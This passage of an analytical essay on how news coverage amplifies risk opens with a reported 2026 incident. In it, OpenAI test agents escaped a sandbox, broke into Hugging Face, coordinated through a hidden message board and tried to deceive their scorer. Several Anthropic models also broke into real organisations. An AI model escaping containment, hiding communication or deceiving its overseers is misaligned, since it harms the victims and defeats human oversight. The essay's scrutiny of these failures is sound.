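Klonick traces the wrong remedy to OpenAI's own words. The company described models so determined that they fought their way out of a test, and she writes that its apology "doubles as an advertisement". As part of the repair work, OpenAI also gained a user for its security products by enrolling Hugging Face in a programme that gives vetted organisations access to its models for defence. Klonick objects that OpenAI described its own failure with awe while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, though she doesn't suggest that it staged the break-in.

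Klonick calls this pattern *criti-hype*, a term from Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech. Vinsel introduced it in the essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products. For example, a campaigner who warns that a chatbot company may soon control the world reinforces the company's claim that its product is powerful. Klonick's own examples include open letters about the risk of extinction, signed by executives who are racing to build the technology.

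Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024, according to *Start Where the Pain Is* from Critical Studies of Education & Technology. He wrote that academics who denounce the harms of technology often prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, over technologies that are hurting people now. That criticism may fit some writing about superintelligence, but it doesn't fit the break-in, which had a real victim.

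A warning can also be true even if it works as an advertisement. If a drug company said that its new painkiller was dangerously strong, the claim might attract some buyers, but a regulator would still need to test the drug's strength. Officials therefore have a reason to check a warning that is called criti-hype, but they can't tell from that label whether the warning is true.

### One company as source, assessor and publicist

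Kasperson and colleagues treated those who assess a risk, those who manage it and the news media as separate amplification stations. An AI company can do much of the work of all three while also being the source of the danger. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, OpenAI's staff investigated it, and most people got their first explanation of it from OpenAI's announcement.

This leaves later stations with little information to correct the signal. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found that national media mostly used the framing in OpenAI's press release. One ABC station reported that OpenAI said its technology had "acted on its own". Security expert Marcus Hutchins remarked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release instead of the marketing team. New York State could assess EDB itself and disagree with the EPA. Nobody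 outside OpenAI could do that for the unreleased model, which even METR's investigators were unable to run.

OpenAI's announcement did contain the facts that support the containment account. In its opening lines, which Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* reproduces, OpenAI said that the models were running with reduced refusals for a test and that it expects such incidents to become more common as capable models spread. The second point makes the break-in sound like part of a wider trend, and reporters could have led with either.

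Other stations had interests too. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, and it publicised the help it got from one of them, the Chinese GLM-5.2. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts the facts but calls the presentation spin. Delangue had shared posts crediting the model with a "heroic stand", but it had analysed the records of an attack that had already succeeded, and it had not identified the culprit. Hugging Face's presentation supports yet another remedy, wider access to downloadable models, and Alexander's criticism weakens Williamson's use of the incident to argue for it.

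People with nothing to sell can also add symbols. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a very popular summary that described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". *Dwarkesh Patel's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a reply by Anil Seth, who writes about consciousness. Seth called the language misleading but agreed on the remedy, which is that companies must greatly improve their testing and sandboxes.

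### Whether OpenAI was advertising

In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the idea that the episode was marketing. He points out that OpenAI had confessed to something that would be a serious crime if done on purpose, which exposed it to lawsuits and regulation, and that the details made it look incompetent. He calls such disclosures "admissions against interest". Casey Newton of Platformer thought the marketing theory ridiculous for similar reasons, since the company had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. Alexander adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training afterwards, which costs money, though Alexander promises to take this back if the pause turns out to have been convenient anyway.

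These replies are strong against people who think the break-in was a stunt, but weaker against Klonick, who herself denies it was a stunt and quotes Mowshowitz in support. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, so OpenAI had little choice about admitting its part, but it could still choose how to word the admission.

A better objection is that OpenAI may not have exaggerated. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, complains that the announcement was too calm and treated the break-in as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI's stated response was to tighten its infrastructure, accepting somewhat slower research, and to report the software flaws. These measures are close to the ones Klonick wants. They also make it hard to accept her claim that a kill switch solves the problem as OpenAI framed it, because OpenAI's plan was mostly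 about containment.

Companies can understate a danger as well. By September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, objects that the company called the attacks "interactions". If a vivid description counts as advertising and a bland one as a cover-up, no wording could show that a company was being straightforward, so officials would do better to ask for the records.

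### Testing the three accounts

METR's August report supports part of each account. People impressed by the models can point to its finding that the agents working together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But the agents spent much of that effort trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts of their work. METR also warned that the AI tools it used for the analysis might have made the agents look more impressive than they were.

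The worst finding for people alarmed by the models is probably that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical but joined it anyway. A month earlier, Klonick had granted that the safety community could plausibly claim vindication, since researchers had warned for years that an agent could escape and attack a real company. But she denied that this made the community's choice of remedy right.

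The way the agents communicated supports the containment account, since they left their messages on a server that supplied software packages to all of them. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and how effective the safeguards were. As a result, the investigation examined the agents closely and the company's conduct much less. OpenAI was not solely responsible for this, because six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had wanted to ask. The imbalance still matters to anyone using the report to choose between a kill switch and an audit, because the investigation tested one side of the question more thoroughly.

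Hugging Face's technical report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, combines the accounts. The company's systems had familiar weaknesses that a capable human could have exploited, and the agents got through by sheer volume, taking about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which led nowhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, likewise reports that researchers found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox, by contrast, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, so Klonick's closing line that someone "left the door open" fits it less well.

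After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests and found 141,006 runs in which a miscommunication had given its models full internet access. In three of them, or about one in 47,000, a model broke into a real organisation. In one of the three, the model worked out that the target was real and stopped. Attacks were rare even though containment had failed completely, which suggests that the model's behaviour matters a good deal. The comparison is rough, because in many of the runs the model may never have discovered that it was online. Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up of the tests, while Mowshowitz thinks the models convinced themselves that real targets were fictional.

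So an incident can involve both a capable model and poor containment, and may call for both kinds of remedy. In July neither would have been enough alone. A shutdown power can't be used until someone notices the problem, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. After that, a shutdown could have limited the damage, since by METR's account the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued past 13 July. An auditor would probably not have found the unknown flaw, but could have asked why isolated agents shared a server and who was watching them. A duty to report might have helped most. According to Mowshowitz's *What Happened*, OpenAI discovered in early July that models in training had been using a hidden message board, made repairs and let the training continue. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

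Mowshowitz's preferred remedy is missing from all three accounts. He thinks that a stronger sandbox will eventually fail and that companies must change the training that teaches models to cheat. He admits that this training is extremely difficult to regulate, because officials have no checkpoint where they could inspect a model that a company never releases.

### Whether the framing changed the law

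If Klonick is right, the story of the too-powerful machine will change what laws contain. So far there is better evidence that the break-in changed their timing. The posted draft of the kill switch bill predates both companies' disclosures, so OpenAI's description of the break-in cannot have inspired the bill's central idea. Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, said in August that the hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). In late November, as incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, he still wanted it passed before the new Congress met (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

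The other kind of remedy had also been proposed before the break-in. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Lieu's co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. When the break-in became public, Moran said it was exactly the situation his bill addressed, and another member of the House, Greg Casar, called for compulsory independent testing. The kill switch bill also requires companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Lawmakers seem to have linked the break-in to proposals they already had, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, and several of those proposals were on Klonick's list.

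Publicity could still have affected the content if lawmakers rewrote the bill after the disclosures. Comparing the July draft with the version that U.S. Congress recorded as introduced on 23 July would help test this. If the sponsors added or widened the shutdown powers after 21 July, that would support Klonick's view. If they added the reporting duties in those two days, the news would have pushed the bill toward the remedies she prefers.

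Publicity might also have helped one existing bill overtake another. Evidence would be a reporting bill that stalled while a shutdown bill with similar backing advanced, along with speeches or committee records in which members gave the agents' power as their reason. Lieu's promotion makes the actual bills hard to compare, because a bill with a sponsor in the party leadership has an advantage regardless of press coverage. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of the three accounts and then ask which remedy they wanted. This would show whether framing can change opinions, but not whether it changed a law.

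If governments do prefer shutdowns, the reason may instead be that shutdowns are quick and don't require a staff of auditors. A researcher would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the preference to publicity. In June, for example, officials forced two models offline before the press had the story of the jailbreak.

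## Does news coverage follow the size of the danger?

The three views differ first on what is wrong with the news coverage. People who expect overreaction think reporters give minor dangers too much space, and people who expect neglect think serious ones get too little. Klonick objects to what the stories contain, so even coverage in proportion to the danger could lead officials to the wrong remedy. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether the volume of coverage matches the danger by counting stories and comparing the counts with some measure of harm. Their answers depend heavily on which measure they use.

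### Causes of death

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the deaths reported in two American newspapers with actual deaths. According to the passage quoted in *Charting Death*, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases. Per death, homicide got roughly 3,000 times as many articles as disease. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as those on disease and accidents.

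In *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny found essentially no relationship between how often a hazard made the news and how many people it killed. The hazards that got the most stories in 1960 were largely the same ones in 1984, so newspapers' idea of what was newsworthy had stayed stable. They also found that the many news stories about the space shuttle did not mention risk until *Challenger* exploded.

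American news coverage still does not match what Americans die from. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage by major outlets. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in the comparison, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people that year, and its share of the news was nearly 4,000 times its share of deaths, according to *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* by Media Cloud, which supplied the article counts for the comparison. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, describe a newspaper study by Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania that reached much the same conclusion.

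One year's deaths are a poor measure of some dangers, though. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 but nearly 3,000 on a single day in 2001. Averaged over the years since, those deaths come to perhaps 150 a year, which would cut the mismatch from 4,000 times to something like 400. That is still very large, but the adjustment matters for AI because the worst feared harms are also rare and large, so a recent death toll is a poor guide to them.

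Part of a newspaper's job is to report what has changed. Heart disease kills about as many people this week as last week, and a minister who already knows that learns little from another article about it. Coverage can therefore be out of proportion to danger even when reporters judge the danger correctly. But anyone who estimates danger by counting headlines, as the availability heuristic leads people to do, will get the ranking badly wrong.

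### 128 hazard events

News coverage appears to follow the size of the danger much more closely when individual events are compared. In the 1992 article where they also replied to critics of the amplification framework, Renn, Kasperson and three colleagues studied 128 hazard events in the United States, from natural disasters to chemical hazards. They counted the press stories about each event and had experts rate its physical effects. Students reported how they saw the events and whether they would act on them, and expert panels estimated the economic and political consequences.

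The volume of coverage was roughly proportional to the physical impact. People's reactions depended more on how many people were exposed to a hazard than on how many it killed or injured. That is reasonable if people treat an event as a sign of what could happen next, since a leak that reaches 10,000 people and harms nobody may still have come close to harming many. More coverage alone did not make the students more willing to act.

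The study has several weaknesses. It relied on students rather than the general public, and the experts had to reconstruct the impacts afterwards. Experts who remember heavy coverage of an event may rate it as bigger for that reason, which would make coverage look better matched to harm than it was. The events also came from a news database, which would not include an accident that no newspaper reported. The study can therefore show whether reporters gave more space to bigger events, but not how many events they missed.

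In *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996) went back to the same 128 events to test the common belief that the media exaggerate risks and the opposite belief that they play down whatever might upset large industries. Only objective variables, such as casualties and the level of damage, had a significant effect on the amount of coverage. How emotional the subject was made no significant difference.

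The result surprised Freudenburg, so he and his colleagues checked whether the alarm lay in the headlines, photographs and loaded words, which the factual summaries used in the first analysis would have missed. They compared the summaries with the original stories and found that the full stories were less emotional than the summaries, even for nuclear and toxic hazards. The best-supported explanation was that reporters let officials set the tone, which made the authorities seem to be behaving more responsibly than the bare facts suggested. Freudenburg concluded, as quoted in *Media underplay technology hazards*, that reporters "may, in fact, be underplaying the dangers" of technology.

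This is good evidence against the idea that newspapers routinely exaggerate accidents, but it doesn't independently confirm the 1992 result because both teams used the same events. Although casualties have a significant effect on coverage, there can still be large exceptions, and a few of them may be enough to cause an overreaction.

Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, wrote in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* (1994) that the amount of coverage an environmental risk gets is unrelated to how serious it is for health, and that most of the coverage is about blame, fear and anger. He also thought alarming content was more common than reassuring content, except perhaps in a crisis, when reporters seem to hold back to prevent panic.

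The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two sides counted different things. Sandman was writing about topics, such as a chemical that people argue over for years, while the 128 cases were events. A bigger explosion gets more coverage than a smaller one, but a danger that kills people one at a time may never produce an event to cover. Radon and asbestos are dangers of this kind, and an AI system that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people would be another. This evidence suggests that the news is most likely to neglect slow, scattered harms, and that claims of exaggeration are weakest for sudden ones.

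### Changing habits and limited space

Reporters' habits also change, so a finding about the press of the 1980s may not hold today. *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press* (Rooke, 2020) analysed 63,423 articles published in British national newspapers between 1985 and 2017, and drew on interviews with 20 journalists. It found little amplification until 1994, then a decade of it. The number of risk stories rose from 803 in 1995 to a peak of 3,187 in 2000, and stories more often presented harm as certain.

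After 2004 the tone of coverage became calmer, although newspapers still printed a great many risk stories. Rooke attributes this mainly to a change in sources. Reporters had relied on campaigners, who were easy to reach and sure of themselves, but now turned to academic scientists, who hedge. From 2015 he saw tentative signs of a reversal, with more opinion pieces and more press releases printed with little editing. If he is right, coverage of the same danger can be alarming or cautious depending on which sources reporters use, and for AI those sources often work for the company that built the model.

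Dangers also compete for space in the news. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) argued that most studies of amplification search for one topic, such as Zika, and so cannot show how its coverage compares with that of everything else in the news. They collected 271,854 articles published by 17 American outlets between 2000 and July 2021 that contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "hazard" or "threat". Software sorted the articles into seven categories. Technology was among the smallest, with 6% of the total.

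The researchers then looked for *signal events*, defined as stories that produced at least two days of abnormally heavy coverage within a month, with 15 or more articles on each day. Only 14 events in two decades qualified, among them Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Five of the 14 concerned Covid-19. The only one in technology was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A series of large data breaches at companies such as Yahoo and Equifax did not qualify. The events held attention for 40 days on average, with a range of 2 to 169 days.

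Covid raised the total amount of risk news by 72% but reduced coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health. Bryce and colleagues believe they are the first to measure such a drop in coverage. American deaths from drug overdoses rose by about 30% in 2020, so the opioid crisis got less coverage as it became more dangerous. Bryce and colleagues did not compare their article counts with any measure of harm, so their data on the 14 events can't establish whether the subjects that dominated the news deserved to. Their result still implies that the attention an AI safety finding gets depends partly on what else happens that week.

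### What the news says about AI

The tone of AI news changed sharply when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared 5,846 articles that 18 popular news sites published in the six months before and the six months after that date. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share of sentences mentioning AI that contained a warning tripled.

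The researchers also read 400 sentences that touched on danger. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in the others it was often neutral or a protection against harm. After the launch, it was the source in about two thirds. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to somewhat under a third.

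Some of the change in language was probably amplification, but the danger had changed too, because millions of people suddenly had a tool that could write a convincing fraudulent email. The researchers did not claim that the launch caused the change in language, and they had no measure of harm to compare it with.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract the harms mentioned in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any harm, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Threats to human existence appeared in 7.2%, and damage to the environment in 1.9%.

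Extinction came well behind jobs and privacy in news coverage, though one might expect it to come first if reporters simply chased the most frightening story. Since extinction has caused no deaths, any coverage of it is infinitely out of proportion to its death toll, which again shows how little we can conclude from death tolls here.

The numbers are also rough, because the language model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, twice the share for existential threats. The researchers reported only the six categories that the model handled well enough, so they left out technical failures of AI systems, the category closest to an AI safety finding.

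*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries by the same researchers, included technical failures, and its model sorted harms more accurately. Technical failures appeared in about a fifth of the American and Israeli articles that described a harm. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each of four other kinds of harm. An article could cover more than one kind.

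| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

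These differences don't show that any country's press misjudged the danger, because the dangers also differ between countries. Losing jobs to AI may well be a greater threat in South Africa, where unemployment is very high, than in Israel.

The comparison within the United States is more informative because all the outlets report on the same national risks. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets and 40.2% of those from outlets slightly right of centre. These shares can't both be proportional to the danger. Malicious use appeared in a larger share of articles from right-wing outlets (43.1%) than from left-wing outlets (36.2%).

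Even where left-wing and right-wing outlets gave a risk a similar share of their coverage, they wrote about different problems. On malicious use, right-wing outlets worried that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinion, and left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread extremist content. On technical failures, the left wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards and the right wrote about losing control of civilisation. Officials would therefore hear about different problems depending on which side's newspapers they read, which gives some support to the view that publicity can point to the wrong remedy. All the articles date from before November 2024, so the incidents of 2026 may have changed this division.

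Readers' comments can focus on different topics from the news they respond to. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) examines 56,468 Korean articles on generative AI from January 2023 to June 2024, along with 68,393 of the most-liked comments on them. The articles were mostly about business, such as cloud services, chipmakers and share prices, while commenters talked about short selling, smartphones, game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

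Kim and Jung compared worries about AI in articles and comments by measuring how closely the wording matched the definitions of 22 known risks. Cybersecurity ranked first in the articles, and misuse ranked first in the comments. Job losses and leaks of sensitive information also ranked higher in the comments than in the articles. In the South Korean government's guidelines, leaks ranked first and false answers second.

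Kim and Jung conclude that the media had limited power to amplify these risks. The evidence is thin. The top five scores for the comments all lie between 0.48 and 0.51, so the ranking could easily change with another sample. Kim and Jung also acknowledge that they had no objective measure of amplification. The safer conclusion is that the press and its readers shared several worries about AI, and that neither gave them most of its attention.

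### Why AI is harder to test

The study of 128 events would be hard to repeat for AI because its first step is to measure harm, and few AI incidents have killed anyone. If 195 of 200 incidents caused no deaths, the number of deaths could not explain why one of those 195 got 5 stories and another got 5,000.

Exposure is also hard to measure. Officials can count the people downwind of a gas leak, but it is much less clear whom the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed in June 2026. It might have exposed everyone whose software had a flaw the model could find, or nobody, if other public models could find the same flaws.

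Many AI safety findings are also near misses, which someone has to look for. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins only when it searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Reporters can't cover an incident that the company hasn't noticed. They can also overlook one that the company has described in a long technical document, as they did with Mythos's escape.

Comparing news coverage with a database of AI incidents does not fully solve these problems, because it largely means comparing the news with itself. Allaham and colleagues point out that the best-known databases, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), describe incidents as the news media reported them.

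Suppose AI systems cause 100 cases of fraud and 100 cases of bad medical advice in a year, and newspapers report 50 of the frauds and 5 of the medical cases. A database compiled from those reports lists 55 incidents, 91% of them frauds. A researcher who uses the database to measure the danger finds that 91% of the coverage was also about fraud, and concludes that coverage matched the danger perfectly, even though newspapers missed 95 of the 100 medical cases.

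Even careful researchers find this circularity hard to avoid. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues chose their search terms from *New York Times* articles and from 2,724 articles that the AI Incident Database had linked to 529 incidents. A harm that journalists had never described would have contributed no search terms.

News reports are still worth collecting. Journalists exposed the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which officials using an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Journalists are also more independent of AI companies than the companies' own testers are. When reporters discover a harm before any agency has counted it, comparing their coverage with official statistics would make accurate reporting look exaggerated.

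### A study that could settle it

A good test for AI would start with every incident and dangerous test result that the main companies, their outside testers and government institutes recorded over two or three years, whether or not any news outlet reported it. A few hundred cases would probably be enough.

Specialists would then rate each finding for how much harm it caused, how much it could have caused, and how much it revealed about later dangers. They would need to see only what people knew at the time, with company and model names removed, so that memories of the coverage could not influence them. Ideally, they would rate each finding before it became public. Two panels with different views on AI risk should rate the findings separately, since a result that held for both would be hard to dismiss.

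Finally, the researchers would count the stories about each finding in a fixed set of outlets, allowing for other major news that week and for whether a company had publicised the finding itself. If the press follows the danger, findings with higher ratings should get more stories. The results would support those who fear overreaction if many minor findings got heavy coverage, and those who fear neglect if many serious ones got none. To test Klonick's view, the researchers would also have to compare the cause reported in each story with the cause investigators later found.

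Such a study could show whether the press ranks AI dangers in roughly the right order, but not how many stories each deserves, because the framework has no scale for that. It would also need records that companies rarely hand over. If researchers relied on voluntary disclosures instead, they would study only the incidents that companies chose to reveal.

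## Does news coverage drive decisions, and which error is more common?

Coverage that misjudges a danger can worsen a decision only if it influences officials. That influence is hard to show, because a rule that follows a burst of news stories may have other causes. An accident may have prompted both the stories and the rule, or officials may have drafted the rule years earlier and waited for a good moment. An official announcement can also set off the coverage.

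### Publicity as a cause

One way to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the danger is to study events that change coverage but not the danger. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) did this with about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. It found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or another big story that crowded it out of the news. The Olympics don't make a disaster less harmful, so the difference almost certainly came from the coverage. This is strong evidence that publicity affects emergency decisions. The effect may be different for an order against a company, because the company will fight it, while few people lobby against disaster relief.

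The evidence on regulation is weaker. In *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) compared how the British state handled radon in homes, dangerous dogs outside the home, pesticide residues, and benzene in the air. They started from the hypothesis that a government steps in only where people can't reasonably protect themselves through the market or the courts, and then does the minimum. Publicity plays no part in this hypothesis. For example, a homeowner can buy a radon test, but a pedestrian can't find out in advance whether a stranger's dog is dangerous.

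Only the rules on dogs came close to fitting the hypothesis. In the other cases, the state did either more or less than it predicted. Public and media opinion helped explain the differences, as did pressure from well-organised interest groups. In some cases the two had opposite effects.

Dangerous dogs are a surprising exception, because Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a standard example of a law rushed through after newspaper reports of attacks. Publicity can evidently prompt a government to intervene when there is also a good reason to. The government may still have chosen the wrong remedy, since critics have long objected that the Act bans breeds when owners are often the problem.

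Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, in *The Government of Risk* (2001), extended the comparison to nine cases, including local road accidents and reoffending by convicted paedophiles. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), they found that Britain had no uniform approach and that different influences can shape different parts of the same system. An outcry might therefore tighten a written standard without changing how often inspectors visit. The comparison can show that opinion matters, but with nine cases and several influences in each, it can't show how much.

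### The masts at Whinney Lane

Officials may also respond to alarm they only expect. In April 1999 the British government set up a scientific inquiry into whether mobile phones and their masts harmed health. The public health minister, Tessa Jowell, said the aim was to "keep ahead of public anxiety". The sociologist Adam Burgess largely accepted this, arguing that ministers, still nervous after the mad cow disease (BSE) scandal, had acted before there was any real popular campaign. If he is right, researchers who look for decisions that follow coverage will miss some of the media's influence.

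Wardman and Löfstedt dispute this account in *Anticipating or Accommodating to Public Concern?* (2018), after interviewing 25 people about an early protest against a phone mast. In October 1998 a phone company began building the mast at Whinney Lane, in a North Yorkshire village. Residents blocked the site with their cars, searched the internet for health risks and enlisted their member of parliament, Phil Willis. Some residents weren't very worried about radiation but thought the health threat would make good publicity. A copywriter among them pitched the story to journalists, and a BBC consumer programme filmed the protesters marching and singing.

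In January 1999 Willis led a well-attended debate in Parliament. A minister promised new planning procedures and mentioned Whinney Lane by name. The government announced the inquiry three months later.

So the publicity probably mattered, but the protest was one of several pressures. By the time of the debate, members of parliament had already tabled 88 written questions about masts. Wardman and Löfstedt did not find out what ministers privately thought, and they acknowledge that other communities may lack the skills of this one, whose members included two lawyers as well as the copywriter.

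The protest seems to have affected the timing of the government's action on health more than its content. A scientific committee held public meetings and recommended limits on exposure while research continued. By several accounts, its advice then made people more anxious, an example of a decision causing alarm.

Governments respond to large disasters in different ways. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, examined what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some reorganised agencies or tightened standards, and others made mostly cosmetic changes. All these events got heavy coverage, so coverage alone can't explain the differences. The cases also all begin with a crisis, so they can't show how often governments change the rules without one.

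### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Even if publicity does make governments act, whether that is good depends on which mistake they would otherwise make. While preparing its collection of neglected warnings, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched more thoroughly and gathered 88 alleged false alarms from critics' books and articles and from interviews with experts.

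A case counted as a false alarm only if a public authority had imposed a measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. That evidence came from reviews by international bodies where possible, otherwise from national reviews, and failing those from journal articles.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) lists a verdict on each of 88 claimed false alarms and concludes that only four were real false alarms. The verdicts add up as follows.

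| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Love Canal, radon in homes, damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| No government measure followed | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Three Mile Island |
| The measure traded one risk for another | 6 | EDB, Alar |
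| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation, a maize disease |

The result weakens the critics' case, because they had chosen these examples to support it. Love Canal and Alar, the leading examples in Kuran and Sunstein's article on availability cascades, are both on the list, and neither qualified.

But the second row leaves much uncertain. Excluding the 24 cases in which no measure followed, critics had considered only part of the risk, or one risk replaced another, 64 cases remain, and the danger is still unsettled in 32 of them. The number of false alarms among the 64 would be 4 (6%) if none of the unsettled dangers turned out to be harmless and 36 (56%) if all of them did. It is also easier to show scientifically that something is harmful than that it is safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one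 substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers' criteria could label a non-existent risk as real. For example, the reviewers counted the assumption that children eat contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin risk was real, and they treated an ambiguous statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

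An opinion piece from Cambridge Network criticizes the definition for leaving out campaigns that led to no regulation. The criticism is accurate, and although the definition is reasonable for a study of governments, it excludes some harm. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

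### A false alarm is not always an overreaction

The review classifies cases by whether a danger existed, not by whether a measure was justified when officials took it. Its finding that American hazardous waste sites were a real risk does not rebut Breyer's complaint that the last stage of cleaning them cost far too much. Officials may therefore have overreacted to some of the 28 real risks.

The swine flu programme of 1976, the closest of the four false alarms to an emergency decision, may have been reasonable even though the alarm was false. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Experts advising President Gerald Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and Congress approved $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

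The epidemic never came. About 40 million of some 200 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. By then, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

Hansen and Tickner report that the 1957 flu pandemic cost the United States $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth spending $135 million on it at any chance of a pandemic above about 2%, ignoring side effects. Experts had reason to think the chance was much higher, because as far as they knew, every new strain had led to a major epidemic.

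The decision looks worse compared with a cautious alternative than with doing nothing. One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this. There was a serious objection to the proposal, which was that waiting might leave too little time to vaccinate people. In 1957, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

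Newspapers did not cause the decision. The alarm came from scientists, and officials worked to stop the press from presenting the outbreak as a "gloom and doom" scenario. If this was an overreaction, less publicity would not have prevented it.

Hansen and Tickner attribute the scarcity of false alarms partly to the courts, cost-benefit analysis and slow procedures that American and European rules have to get through. Emergency orders skip most of these checks, so the low rate of false alarms among ordinary rules is only weak evidence that orders like the one against Fable 5 are rarely false alarms.

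### Warnings that leave no record

Lists of famous mistakes can't show which kind is more common, however carefully researchers check them. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings over several decades, and 100 of them concern real dangers. The government acts on 60 of those 100 warnings and on 90 of the 900 false alarms.

Suppose a government receives 1,000 warnings, 100 of them about real dangers. Officials act on 150 warnings, including 60 of the real ones, and ignore the other 850. A historian of disasters would find that officials ignored 40 of the 100 real dangers, and a historian of scares would find that 90 of the 150 interventions, or 60%, were needless. Both would be right, but both would miss the 810 ignored warnings that came to nothing, because historians rarely write about such cases. When officials ignored a warning, they were right 95% of the time.

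Histories of successes are also unreliable, because when a government acts in time on a real danger, little happens and critics may later call the warning a scare. Critics included damage to the ozone layer in their list of false alarms.

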